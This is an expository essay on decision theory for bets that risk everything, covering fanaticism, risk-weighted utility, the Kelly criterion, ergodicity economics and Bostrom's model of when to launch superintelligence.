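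The argument Wilkinson considers strongest involves the ancient Indus Valley, about which historians know little. Someone who judges outcomes by the total value of all history, and is very unsure how good life was there, must choose between a modest sure benefit and a long shot at an enormous one. If their uncertainty about the past has the right shape, with a wide enough spread of very good and very bad possibilities, the long shot is at least as likely as the sure benefit to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some. This advantage is called stochastic dominance, and nearly all decision theorists agree that an option that has it is better. So even someone who rejects fanaticism must take the long shot. But that person also knows that if archaeologists established exactly how good life in the Indus Valley was, they would stop preferring the long shot, whatever the answer. Wilkinson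 considers it irrational to hold a preference while knowing this.

Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, replies that fanatics have the same problem. Suppose a fanatic can play one of two separate St. Petersburg games, and the second has slightly better prizes, so it is the better choice. If the fanatic learned what the second game would pay, the prize would be finite, and they would rather play the first game than accept any finite prize. They too can predict that learning the prize would reverse their preference, whatever it was. Russell proves that Wilkinson's principle and stochastic dominance together rule out fanaticism, so the principle cannot support it.

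Russell makes a similar reply to the complaint that timid people must care about distant galaxies. Game W is the St. Petersburg game with prizes of lives (2, 4, 8 and so on) instead of dollars. Games X and Y have the same chances, but each prize is one life smaller, so W is better than either. If distant events make no difference, then playing W both here and in a distant galaxy must be better than playing X here and Y there. Russell then links the games with an extra coin. If it lands heads, X saves one life and Y saves one fewer than twice the number W saves. If it lands tails, X and Y swap places. Together, X and Y always save as many lives as two copies of W. So if only the number of lives counts, the claim that distant events never matter leads to a contradiction, whether or not one accepts fanaticism.

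Narrower versions of both principles still support fanaticism. In one version, distant events don't matter when the gambles have only finitely many possible outcomes. Russell sees no clear reason to accept the narrow version if the general one is false, and he doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true. So nobody has to take the devil's last ticket because of these arguments, though every consistent alternative also has strange implications.

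A fanatic won't always gamble. Russell describes a matching view about losses, on which any certain loss is worth accepting to avoid even a tiny chance of a large enough disaster. He starts with an ordinary case: a woman with a slight cough misses her mother's birthday party because her grandfather will be there and she might have COVID-19, though she probably doesn't. Someone fanatical about gains would naturally hold this view too, though logic doesn't require it. If an enormous future is at stake, a fanatic might refuse a bet that would greatly benefit everyone alive, because it adds a minute risk of extinction.

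### Can caution itself be rational?

Expected value can't explain why anyone would refuse a favourable gamble, unless they have measured the outcomes wrongly. The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks a person can measure the outcomes correctly and still reasonably refuse. In her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, a person has a utility for each outcome and also a risk function, r, which shows how much weight they give to a probability. For a bet with two possible outcomes:

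risk-weighted expected utility = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

The person starts with the utility of the worse outcome, since they will get at least that much, and adds the possible improvement in utility, weighted by r(p) instead of its probability p. If there are more than two outcomes, they start with the worst and add each further improvement, weighted by r of the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person has a function like r(p) = p², which gives a 50% chance of an improvement a weight of only 25%.

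A person who squares the probability of winning before multiplying it by the payoff would refuse Cowen's 51% chance of doubling the world's value, because it scores 0.51² × 2 = 0.52 and refusing scores 1. They would accept a 90% chance of doubling, which scores 0.9² × 2 = 1.62. If winning multiplies the world's value by R, they break even when the risk of losing everything is 1 − 1/√R. That is 29% for a doubling and 68% for a tenfold gain, compared with 50% and 90% without squaring.

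Buchak's theory is useful because it separates caution from diminishing returns. *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (Pettigrew 2022) gives the example of a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Expected utility favours the gamble by 50 to 49, and diminishing returns can't justify choosing the sure 49. If Buchak's theory is applied with the probability of seeing 100 squared, the gamble scores 25, so she takes the 49.

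This kind of caution makes a person refuse bets that are only slightly favourable, but it doesn't protect them from the devil. With p squared, each trade still multiplies the ticket's score by 10 × 0.999², or about 9.98, so the person makes all 50,000 trades. Beckstead and Thomas point out that, unless utility has a ceiling, a large enough prize outweighs any positive r(p), which means the person will accept any risk short of certain loss if the prize is large enough.

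The main objection to Buchak comes from the independence axiom, a basic assumption of expected utility theory. According to the axiom, if two gambles give the same result in some circumstances, that shared result shouldn't affect which gamble a person prefers. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, describe two choices in which a person using Buchak's theory can break it:

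- a small benefit for certain, or a 98% chance of the small benefit, a 1% chance of a large one and a 1% chance of nothing
- a 2% chance of the small benefit, or a 1% chance of the large one

The choices differ only in 98% of cases, where both options give the small benefit in the first choice and nothing in the second. Independence therefore requires the same preference about the remaining 2% in both. But many people prefer the certain benefit in the first choice and the chance of the large benefit in the second. If the small benefit is worth 1 and the large one 10, someone who squares probabilities agrees with them. The certain benefit scores 1 and its alternative 0.981, while the 1% chance of the large benefit scores 0.001 and its alternative 0.0004. Expected utility can't fit both preferences, because the large benefit would have to be worth less than 2 in the first choice and more than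 2 in the second.

Buchak replies that a person may reasonably care about features of a gamble as a whole, including how bad its worst outcome is. In the first choice, the shared 98% is part of a guarantee that the person gives up by taking the gamble, whereas in the second choice neither option offers a guarantee. On her view, attitudes to risk are judgements about how to pursue one's goals under uncertainty, and it is reasonable to put more effort into securing a good worst outcome than a good best one. She keeps a weaker form of independence, which applies when the possible circumstances fall in the same order, from worst to best, under each gamble.

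Her reply seems good for a single large decision, but a problem remains when there are several. Wilkinson, citing the philosopher Ray Briggs, notes that people who give up independence may judge decisions differently when they consider them one at a time than when they consider them together. Take a fair coin toss that gains 2.9 units of utility or loses 1. With a risk function of p squared, a single toss has a value of −0.025, so the person refuses it. Two tosses considered together have a value of about 0.44, so the person accepts them. The theory alone doesn't settle whether they should refuse both or accept both.

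### Would a cautious person want humanity to survive?

Pettigrew argues that caution can favour bringing about human extinction rather than preventing it, because a long future could be very bad. He compares two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund tries to secure a long and happy future, but by making a long future more likely, it also slightly raises the chance of a long and miserable one. For example, research on dangerous viruses might help people prevent pandemics but could also help someone who wanted to hold societies to ransom. The Quiet End Foundation works towards a painless end to humanity.

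The changes in probability below are Pettigrew's, where ε is a very small number. The utilities and present chances are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Future | Utility | Present chance | Change from the Happy Future Fund | Change from the Quiet End Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 100 | 10% | +3ε | −2ε |
| Middling | 10 | 40% | +2ε | −2ε |
| Extinction within a century | 1 | 40% | −6ε | +6ε |
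| Long and miserable | −100 | 10% | +ε | −2ε |

A donation to the Happy Future Fund gains 214ε in expected utility, and one to the Quiet End Foundation loses 14ε. When p is squared, the donation to the Happy Future Fund loses about 83ε and the one to the Quiet End Foundation gains about 292ε. The ranking changes because squaring multiplies a small change in a probability by about twice that probability. Changes to the 90% chance of avoiding the long miserable future are therefore multiplied by about 1.8, while changes to the 10% chance of the long happy future are multiplied by only about 0.2.

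Caution doesn't always favour extinction. If the present chances were 60% for the long happy future, 30% for the middling one, 9% for early extinction and 1% for long misery, the same cautious person would prefer the Happy Future Fund. Pettigrew also mentions a 2019 lecture in which Buchak used her own theory to reach different conclusions. She argued that people should spend money first on preventing extinction, then on improving the health of those alive today, and only then on raising the chance of a wonderful distant future. The two probably disagree partly about whether extinction or a miserable future is the worst outcome.

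Pettigrew goes further and argues that morality requires caution in such cases. He thinks a person whose choice affects others should combine the risk attitudes of everyone affected and give extra weight to the more cautious ones. In one of his examples, a lead hiker must decide in bad weather whether to keep climbing for a magnificent view, and can't consult the others on the rope. If some of them are known to be cautious, most people would say the leader should turn back.

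Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think people would say this because the leader would be exposing others to serious harm without their consent. They doubt that other people's attitudes to risk should matter in themselves, and they show that counting them can make a decision impossible. Suppose a woman could have a child in her twenties who would grow up cautious and have an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life. Or she could wait until her thirties and have a different child, who would grow up to love risk and would certainly have a satisfactory life. If she has the cautious child, that child's attitude favours having waited, but if she waits, the other child's attitude favours having taken the gamble, so either choice turns out to be wrong. Decisions about humanity's survival also affect who will exist and what those people will be like, so the same difficulty arises.

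Their last objection applies even to someone who agrees that caution is required. A person who fears a long miserable future can work directly against permanent totalitarianism, war or factory farming. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to shift probability from misery to better futures than to shift the same amount from misery to extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also doubt that humanity would end itself peacefully, since that would require everyone to stop having children. Attempts to hasten the end would probably involve weapons or environmental destruction, which could make a long miserable future more likely. In the retitled version of his paper, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew remains agnostic about what to make of his conclusion, and expects many readers to reject one of the argument's moral assumptions instead.

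## Does it matter whether the bet is made once or many times?

Each round of Cowen's game multiplies the expected value of the world by 1.02, so after ten rounds it has risen by 22%. The chance that anything still exists is then 0.51¹⁰, or about 1 in 840. In that case there are 1,024 Earths, which account for all of the expected value.

Better odds only slow the decline in a civilisation's chance of survival as it repeats the bet. If it takes a hundred separate bets, staking everything each time, and each has a 99% chance of going well, it has a 37% chance of never losing. To have a 99% chance of surviving all hundred, it would need about a 99.99% chance of winning each one.

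These figures assume the bets are independent. Suppose the 1% risk comes instead from a single unknown fact, such as whether a certain kind of experiment is deadly. If people survive the first experiment, they know the others are safe, so the chance of surviving all hundred is still 99%.

Someone who goes by expected value will stake everything on a very favourable bet, however many times it is offered. The expected result of a series of independent bets is the product of the expected results of each one, so staking everything every time maximises it.

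### Kelly's answer

In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much a gambler should stake on a repeated favourable bet. Suppose someone with $1,000 can bet on a coin that they call correctly 75% of the time, and a correct call doubles whatever they stake. If they stake everything on each of 40 flips, their expected wealth is about $11 billion, but they have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of having any money left. If they stake half their money each time and win 30 of the 40 flips, the average number, they end up with about $187,000.

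Half turns out to be the best fraction for this coin. To see why, let f be the fraction staked and b the profit on each dollar staked, so that b = R − 1. A win multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + bf and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over a long series the share of wins approaches p, by the law of large numbers, so the average growth per bet, measured in logarithms, approaches:

p ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

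Growth is fastest where the slope of this expression is zero:

pb/(1 + bf) = (1 − p)/(1 − f)

Solving for f gives the Kelly criterion:

f = p − (1 − p)/b

For the 75% coin, b is 1, so f is 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.5. In Cowen's game, someone who could choose how much to stake would bet 2% of the Earth.

The payoff b appears only in the formula's second term, (1 − p)/b, which shrinks towards zero as b grows. So f never rises above p, however large the payoff.

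| Chance of winning | R = 2 | R = 10 | R = 1,000 | Unlimited payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 9.9% | 10% |
| 51% | 2% | 45.6% | 50.95% | 51% |
| 75% | 50% | 72.2% | 74.97% | 75% |
| 99% | 98% | 98.9% | 98.999% | 99% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A Kelly bettor therefore stakes everything only when the win is certain, however large the payoff. Someone who maximises expected value would stake everything in every cell of the table where the Kelly fraction is above zero.

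Bankman-Fried knew Kelly's formula and rejected it. Constantin's *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad* quotes a 2020 Twitter thread in which he imagined having $100,000 and a 10% chance of winning 10,000 times his stake. The formula gives a stake of about $10,000, but he said he would probably bet $50,000 because his utility was closer to linear than logarithmic.

Overbetting can ruin a gambler even when the odds are good. With the 75% coin, anyone who keeps staking more than about 84% of their money will eventually lose nearly all of it, though their expected wealth keeps rising. People find it hard to judge how much to stake. In *The Kelly Criterion*, Lynn describes an experiment in which Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey gave $25 each to 61 people with financial or quantitative training. The participants had half an hour to bet on a coin that they knew would land heads 60% of the time, and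 could win up to $250. If they had followed Kelly's formula, which recommends staking 20% of their money each time, about 95% of them should have reached the maximum. Only 21% did, and 28% went bust.

### Ten risky technologies

Some people who want AI development to slow down apply Kelly's result to civilisation. They think science and technology are excellent bets and excessive caution has done great harm. For example, they blame opponents of nuclear power for the world's continued reliance on fossil fuels. Leaded petrol and thalidomide did harm, but society mostly recovered. They conclude that people should bet boldly on new technology as long as each bet risks much less than everything.

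If a society tries ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going well, some people may die in accidents while most live in safety and abundance. If it instead tries ten technologies that each have an even chance of destroying the world, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving them all.

The even odds are only an illustration, and the contrast between the two societies doesn't depend on them, because later successes can make up for a partial loss but not a total one. Some critics complain that using even odds assumes the conclusion. If each technology had a 99% chance of going well, the chance of surviving all ten would be about 90%.

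The people who make this argument allow exceptions, such as the first vaccination, which they accept was right despite a minute chance of creating a germ that killed everyone. Kelly's formula rules out that exception, because it gives a full stake only if p is exactly 100%. Anyone who approves of the vaccination therefore accepts that a small enough risk of losing everything is worth taking for a good enough reason.

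Another objection is that research comes in steps. Chess programs, image generators and chatbots were separate projects, and a Kelly bettor would stake more after each success and less after each failure. A society could likewise build a few nuclear plants, see how they perform and then decide whether to build more.

This is good advice as long as people could still respond after a failed step. But if failure at one step would kill everyone, taking that step means staking everything, even if it is a small part of the programme. Earlier successes can raise confidence that the step will go well, provided the new system would fail in the same ways as the old ones, but they don't reduce what people would lose if it failed.

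### Does repetition make a bet safer?

Many people believe that a good bet becomes safer if they can take it often enough. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, an article from the 1960s, Samuelson describes a bet he offered to colleagues over lunch. They would win $200 if they called a coin toss correctly and lose $100 if they didn't. One refused because he would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain, but said he would accept a hundred such bets.

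He would have had a better than 99% chance of coming out ahead, since he needed only 34 correct calls. He could also have lost $10,000. Samuelson proved that someone who maximises expected utility can't consistently make both choices if they would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth they might reach along the way. Such a person would rather stop before the hundredth toss, whatever had happened so far. That effectively makes the ninety-ninth toss the last, so they would refuse it too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier toss.

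The condition about wealth matters. Samuelson allowed in a footnote that a long series could be worth accepting if early winnings would make a person willing to take later tosses. Ross (1999) went further and showed that accepting long series of good bets is consistent with expected utility theory and quite common.

Samuelson thought his colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $2 against $1. An insurance company that covers more ships can lose more in total, and its owners become safer only if more people share the ownership, so that each bears a smaller part of the risk. A civilisation that takes a second bet at full stakes adds a risk without dividing the first, so the prospect of many such bets is no reason to accept any of them.

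### Growth or taste?

A gambler who maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth will bet exactly as Kelly recommends. Kelly's critics therefore describe his rule as expected utility theory with one particular utility function, which nobody has to share. *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (Toda, 2023) compares maximising expected utility with maximising long-run growth for an investor who divides money between a safe asset and a risky one. An investor with relative risk aversion γ puts 1/γ times as much into the risky asset as someone who maximises growth. The two agree only if γ = 1, and at γ = 2 the investor takes half the growth-maximising position.

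Kelly gave a different reason for using logarithms, which he said had nothing to do with the value a gambler attaches to money. When someone reinvests their winnings, each bet multiplies their wealth, so the logarithms of the results add up and the law of large numbers applies to them. Constantin argues on these grounds that Kelly's rule suits anyone who cares about their wealth after many bets and is willing to ignore vanishingly unlikely outcomes.

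One of her readers pointed out that outcomes with zero probability add nothing to an average, so they can't be why staking everything has the highest expected value, as she had written. After any finite number of bets, an unbroken run of wins still has a small positive probability. If the bet is favourable, the prize for that run grows faster than its probability falls.

Samuelson accepted the mathematics behind the Kelly rule but rejected the rule itself. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979, reprinted 2011), he granted that if he bets according to his own taste for risk, a Kelly bettor will almost certainly end up richer than him if they play for long enough. But he argued that a very high chance of ending up richer doesn't guarantee higher expected utility, because the remaining outcomes matter too.

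Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, defends the Kelly rule but agrees that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct. Ziemba describes 1,000 simulated gamblers who each start with $1,000 and make 700 Kelly bets, with an average profit of 14% on the money staked. Of these, 870 finish ahead, including 166 who finish with more than $100,000, while the unluckiest finishes with $18. Staking half the Kelly amount raises the number who finish ahead to 954 and the worst result to $145, but only one gambler passes $100,000.

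*On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* presents theory and evidence that Kelly's strategy may need a great many plays to outperform other strategies when risks are high, as they are in many business ventures. A civilisation that stakes everything on each bet may not survive that many plays.

### Averages over time

In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, the physicists Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) want to evaluate gambles without utility functions. They consider a fair coin that multiplies a person's wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. The average result is a gain of 5% per toss, so the expected value of one dollar after a hundred tosses is about $131. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so someone who starts with a dollar and gets fifty of each is left with about half a cent.

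Peters and Gell-Mann propose maximising the rate at which wealth grows over time, rather than expected wealth. They reject expected wealth because it averages over many parallel copies of a person, as if the lucky copies could share their winnings with the unlucky ones, whereas a real person lives through one sequence of events. In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011), Peters also complains that people who are free to choose any utility function can abuse that freedom to justify reckless behaviour.

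Economists have replied that expected utility theory never assumed any parallel copies. According to Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, the theory applies to a single decision by a single person, and its standard justifications don't involve averages over people or time. They also give an example in which maximising the growth rate is plainly wrong. A person with $10,000 must choose between two processes, each lasting three rounds:

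- **Process A** divides their wealth by 1,000 in every round, which leaves them with practically nothing.
- **Process B** multiplies their wealth by ten in each round with a probability of 99.99%. The rest of the time it divides their wealth by 10 to the power of 200,000.

Process B gives the person a better than 99.9% chance of ending with $10 million. Yet Process A has the higher average growth rate, because the rare loss in Process B is extreme enough to outweigh all its other outcomes. The growth rate would be a good guide over hundreds of thousands of rounds, but this person plays only three.

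Peters and Gell-Mann admit that their methods offer "little insight" into gambles that people take only once. They think economists rely too much on such examples, because every gamble affects what a person can do afterwards. Someone who loses their house, for instance, can't bet it again. The exception they mention is a coin toss after which the player drops dead. In the 2011 paper *Menger 1934 revisited*, Peters likewise grants that a time average means something in practice only if there is enough time for the relevant possibilities to occur.

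A civilisation's bet is only partly like their exception, because after a win people will still face other choices. But taking the bet once offers no growth rate that almost everyone could expect, because the civilisation carries on with probability p and otherwise nothing is left to grow.

### When staking everything repeatedly is right

Imagine a town in which all 1,024 residents have a fatal parasite. For one gold coin, a pharmacist will cure one resident chosen at random. The town has only one coin, and the pharmacist offers it a bet with a 51% chance of doubling all its money and a 49% chance of losing it all. The town can take this bet as often as it likes.

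If the town spends the coin at once, each resident has a 1 in 1,024 chance of living. If it keeps playing until it has either lost or won ten times in a row, each resident has about a 1 in 840 chance. The numbers are the same as in ten rounds of Cowen's game, but here staking everything each time is the better choice. If the town loses the bet, it loses one cure, and the other 1,023 residents would have died anyway, whereas in Cowen's game everyone would have lived if nobody had played.

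Even in this town, staking everything is best only because the pharmacist won't accept a smaller stake. Suppose the town could choose its stake and had unlimited time. Betting one coin at a time would give it about a 4% chance of winning enough to cure everyone. Betting a hundredth of a coin at a time would raise the chance to 98%, but would take millions of bets. With a deadline of twenty bets, the best strategy would be somewhere in between.

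The example also assumes that each coin does as much good as the last, which large donors can't usually count on. Constantin points out that the first grant to an organisation generally achieves more than the tenth. She therefore doubts that Bankman-Fried was right to treat two billion dollars of donations as twice as good as one billion.

### One bet that nobody can divide

Kelly's formula compares stakes of different sizes, but an indivisible bet allows only two: nothing or everything. Staking nothing gives zero growth, while staking everything gives a growth rate of minus infinity whenever the chance of winning is below 100%. A strict Kelly bettor would therefore refuse even a one-in-a-trillion risk of total loss, whatever the prize.

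The minus infinity comes from the logarithm of zero. It makes sense for a gambler who goes all in for ever, because they are practically certain to go broke. But someone who makes the bet once goes broke with a probability of only 1 − p, and may not think going broke is infinitely bad. Lynn shows how much this matters by adding a reserve that the gambler can't stake, such as the ability to earn a living, so that the worst result is finite. *Kelly Criterion is for Cowards* calculates that counting future earnings worth a fifth of a person's savings raises the right stake on the 75% coin from 50% of those savings to 60%. If future earnings are worth more than the savings, the person should stake all of the savings.

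Extinction leaves no such reserve, but people can still disagree about how bad it is. In Jones's logarithmic formula, for example, extinction is as bad as living on about 1/400 of today's consumption, which is a terrible but finite loss.

A different utility function shows why a rule for divisible bets may not carry over to indivisible ones. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of their wealth, as the mathematician Gabriel Cramer suggested in the eighteenth century. If they could choose any stake on the 75% coin, they would stake 80% of their wealth. If they had to stake everything or nothing, they would stake everything, because the payoff is large enough. Counting their current wealth as 1, their expected utility is 0.75 × √2, or about 1.06, if they bet and 1 if they refuse.

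So Kelly's argument can't show that a single bet at full stakes is always wrong. It does give people a reason to look for ways to reduce the stake before they treat a bet as indivisible, and to ask whether similar bets will follow. A civilisation that wants to keep its total risk over ten such bets to about 1% can accept only about 0.1% in each.

A strict Kelly bettor also needs to be able to refuse the bet without risking total loss. If a civilisation might destroy itself whether or not it takes the bet, both choices score minus infinity and the formula can't rank them.

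## What if refusing the bet is also dangerous, or the bet can wait?

A bet that stakes everything looks different to someone who is likely to lose everything anyway. The baseline is what happens, with its own risks, if people refuse the bet. Cowen's game has a safe baseline, because the Earth carries on if nobody plays. Suppose instead that refusing leaves a chance d of total loss. Refusing is then worth 1 − d rather than 1, and someone who goes by expected value accepts when pR is greater than 1 − d. The break-even risk becomes:

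1 − (1 − d)/R

R is still the ratio of a win to the stake as it stands today. If winning would double the stake, the break-even risk is 50% when refusing is safe and 75% when refusing carries a 50% chance of ruin. If winning would only preserve what people already have, R is 1 and the break-even risk is d, so they should accept the bet if its risk is smaller than the risk of refusing.

People can also refuse a bet today and take it later. Waiting helps if the odds improve quickly enough to make up for the danger people face in the meantime, so that danger doesn't by itself justify betting now.

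### When a gambler should overbet

Zvi Mowshowitz (2018), in *The Art of the Overbet*, describes four situations in which gamblers should stake far more than Kelly's rule allows. In one, failing to win is fatal. The hero of the film *Rounders* owes the Russian mob $15,000 and has only $10,000. He won't run, and keeping the $10,000 would not save him, so he looks for a poker game. Mowshowitz also tells of a founder who couldn't pay his staff and saved his company by gambling in Las Vegas. He says the company was UPS, but a reader pointed out that the founder was apparently Fred Smith of FedEx, who gambled $5,000, won $27,000 and paid the fuel bill.

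Sometimes losing the whole stake is tolerable, or carrying on without a big bet is not worth much. Mowshowitz describes sports gamblers who stake 1–3% of their savings at a time while living on their winnings. Rent and food take most of the profit, so their savings barely grow even if they pick winners well. When he started betting on sports, he set aside a fixed sum and bet far more of it than the Kelly criterion recommends until he had doubled it a few times. In a later attempt he lost everything he had set aside and was glad, because it let him move on.

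At other times a person can't really lose everything. In another film, *Defending Your Life*, a man pays over $2,000, a third of his money, to avoid a middle seat on a flight. Mowshowitz thinks the seat wasn't worth it, but that the man spent only a very small part of his resources, since he kept his health, his friends and his ability to work.

In the remaining case, the loss is coming anyway. Some people have relatives who expect anyone with cash to spend it, so their savings will soon be gone whatever they do. They lose little by taking a risky bet that might lift them out of poverty. Mowshowitz thinks something similar applies in old age, and finds it odd that a person who is about to die would play it safe.

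A civilisation that stakes itself has no friends or future earnings outside the bet, and few people would call extinction tolerable. The remaining reasons to bet are that refusing is fatal or that the loss is coming anyway. The *Rounders* player had to pay the next day and had already ruled out running. Anyone who compares a civilisation to him has to show that ruin is close and that no safer option would prevent it.

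### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that people alive today are in roughly this position. He compares AI development to heart surgery. A patient with advanced coronary disease might live for several more months without an operation. The operation could kill them the same day, but if it succeeds they gain many healthy years. Critics of AI development often compare it to Russian roulette, but someone who declines to play Russian roulette is safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects nearly everyone now alive to die within decades unless medicine improves radically. A superintelligence with suitable goals might cure disease and reverse ageing.

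His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it, and counts only people who already exist. They have about 40 years left on average, since global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If a launch succeeds, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when:

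(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%. The payoff ratio is 1,400/40, or 35, and the break-even risk is 1 − 1/35.

The break-even risk is much lower if ageing turns out to be hard to cure. If success adds only 20 years, R is 60/40, or 1.5, and the break-even risk drops to 33%. It rises to 67% if life after the launch is also twice as good. The 97% figure therefore depends on a cure for ageing that reaches everyone, and Bostrom leaves aside the question of who would benefit.

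It also depends on counting a year of life in the thirty-first century as much as one next year. With discounting, as in Jones's model, the value of future life is the value of one year divided by the sum of the mortality rate and the discount rate. At a 3% discount rate, that sum is 5.5% without superintelligence and about 3.1% with it, so R is about 1.8 and the break-even risk is 44%. If life after the launch is twice as good, the break-even risk is 72%.

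Longer lives may also bring diminishing returns. Bostrom uses a typical estimate from health economics, that the utility of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power of 0.74. On its own, this lowers the highest acceptable risk of death only from 97% to 93%, because a 35-fold gain in remaining years is still very large. Someone with this utility function would refuse a fair coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them, as Bostrom thinks most people would. But they would accept a 40% chance of immediate death for the same doubling, and it is hard to believe many people would.

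### How long should the patient wait?

A patient may put off an operation if surgeons are getting better at it. Bostrom therefore adds a rate at which safety research reduces the risk. If the rate is 10% a year, a 50% risk falls to 45% after one year and 40.5% after two. Waiting costs lives. The model gives everyone now alive a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which works out at 40 more years on average. (The actual death rate is under 1% a year at present, but each person's risk rises with age.)

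The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give the best delay for many combinations. These are the results when the risk starts at 50%:

| | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 3% discounting | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 3% discounting, later life twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
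| The same, with diminishing returns | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years | 1.6 years |

Without discounting, people should wait longest when research progresses at a moderate pace, because waiting achieves little when progress is very slow and very fast progress soon completes the work. Discounting lengthens the wait because it shrinks the value of the distant centuries that a successful launch would add. But if life after the launch would be much better than life today, discounting can shorten the wait, because impatient people want the improvement sooner.

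A short wait can still leave a large risk. In the bottom row, when the risk falls by 10% a year, people launch after 8.4 years at a risk of about 21%. When the risk falls by 50% a year, they launch sooner and at a risk of only 4%.

Nobody would know the true risk in advance, so Bostrom also models safety testing. The system starts with one of seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, all equally likely. Researchers test it each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and its chance of failing the test equals its risk at that moment. By the first test, the average risk across the seven levels has fallen from 50% to 40%. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24%, and a fail raises it to about 64%. One pass is weak evidence, since a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five.

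With tests, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average delay from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the delay from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because good results make people willing to launch sooner. Testing increases expected utility in every scenario, though by less than 4%. Bostrom attributes the small gains partly to how few tests he assumes and how little each one reveals. He also notes that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

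### The old and the young

People vary widely around the average of 40 years left to live. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. Under Bostrom's basic formula, without discounting, someone with ten years left should want to launch after about four months, at a risk of 48%. Someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years, until the risk is 13%, by which time the older person would probably be dead.

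People who are sick, poor or miserable also have reason to prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose or less time to wait. Bostrom adds that many ethical theories give extra weight to the worst off, which would make the best launch date for society earlier. On an opposing view, which he calls the "full cup", dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond 70 adds little. On that view, the old have already had what matters and the young could lose it, so society should wait longer.

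Bostrom rejects this because he thinks illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove, are the main reasons old age seems unattractive. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but much weaker evidence that a ninth century of life would be worth as much as a ninth decade.

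Many old people would also accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake. Bostrom replies that the young care about their parents and grandparents too, and guesses that these concerns roughly cancel out.

### A pause just before deployment

Bostrom thinks some years of waiting are more useful than others. Before a superintelligent system exists, researchers can only study weaker ones and develop methods they hope will carry over. Once they have the system, they can test it under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to speed up their own work. He therefore assumes a burst of progress when the system first becomes available, followed by diminishing returns.

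In one scenario, the system is ready now, and its risk of killing everyone falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the following five years and 2% a year after that. If the risk starts at 5%, the best pause lasts 3.6 months. If it starts at 20% or 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, until progress slows to 5% a year. By then the risk has roughly halved, so a system that started at 50% would still have about a 26% chance of killing everyone.

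If the system is ten years away and people can choose how quickly to build it, they should often hurry. With a starting risk of 20% and safety work reducing it by 5% a year, they would build the system at once and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on his assumption that most of the quick safety progress comes at the end. If researchers learned as much from weaker systems, there would be less reason to hurry.

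The pause would be hard to carry out. Bostrom thinks the least troublesome kind is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, because the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he also says that any lead today is only a few months, which is shorter than the pause his own model often favours. A longer one would need an agreement between competitors or action by governments. Bostrom lists many ways this could go wrong:

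- Development could move to less cautious countries or secret military projects.
- Computing power could build up during the pause, so that progress afterwards is sudden and more dangerous.
- A pause that comes too early could seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later.
- Enforcing it worldwide could require an oppressive system of control.

He also worries that a temporary pause might never end, because the people in charge would usually be neither very old nor very ill and would always have reasons to wait a little longer. One reader raised a related problem. If the best delay under the model is three years, and people apply the model again a year later to everyone then alive, the best delay might still be three years, and so on for ever. But if safety research is making progress, the risk will be lower after a year, so the remaining delay will be shorter.

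### The people who don't exist yet

Bostrom's earlier work made him a leading advocate of protecting humanity's long-term future, so many readers were surprised that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* left future generations out. One reader, commenting on the online version, imagined earlier generations applying the same reasoning. If they had gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, humanity would probably have died out long ago. By Bostrom's simplest calculation, they should have refused any chance of success below 3% and accepted anything better.

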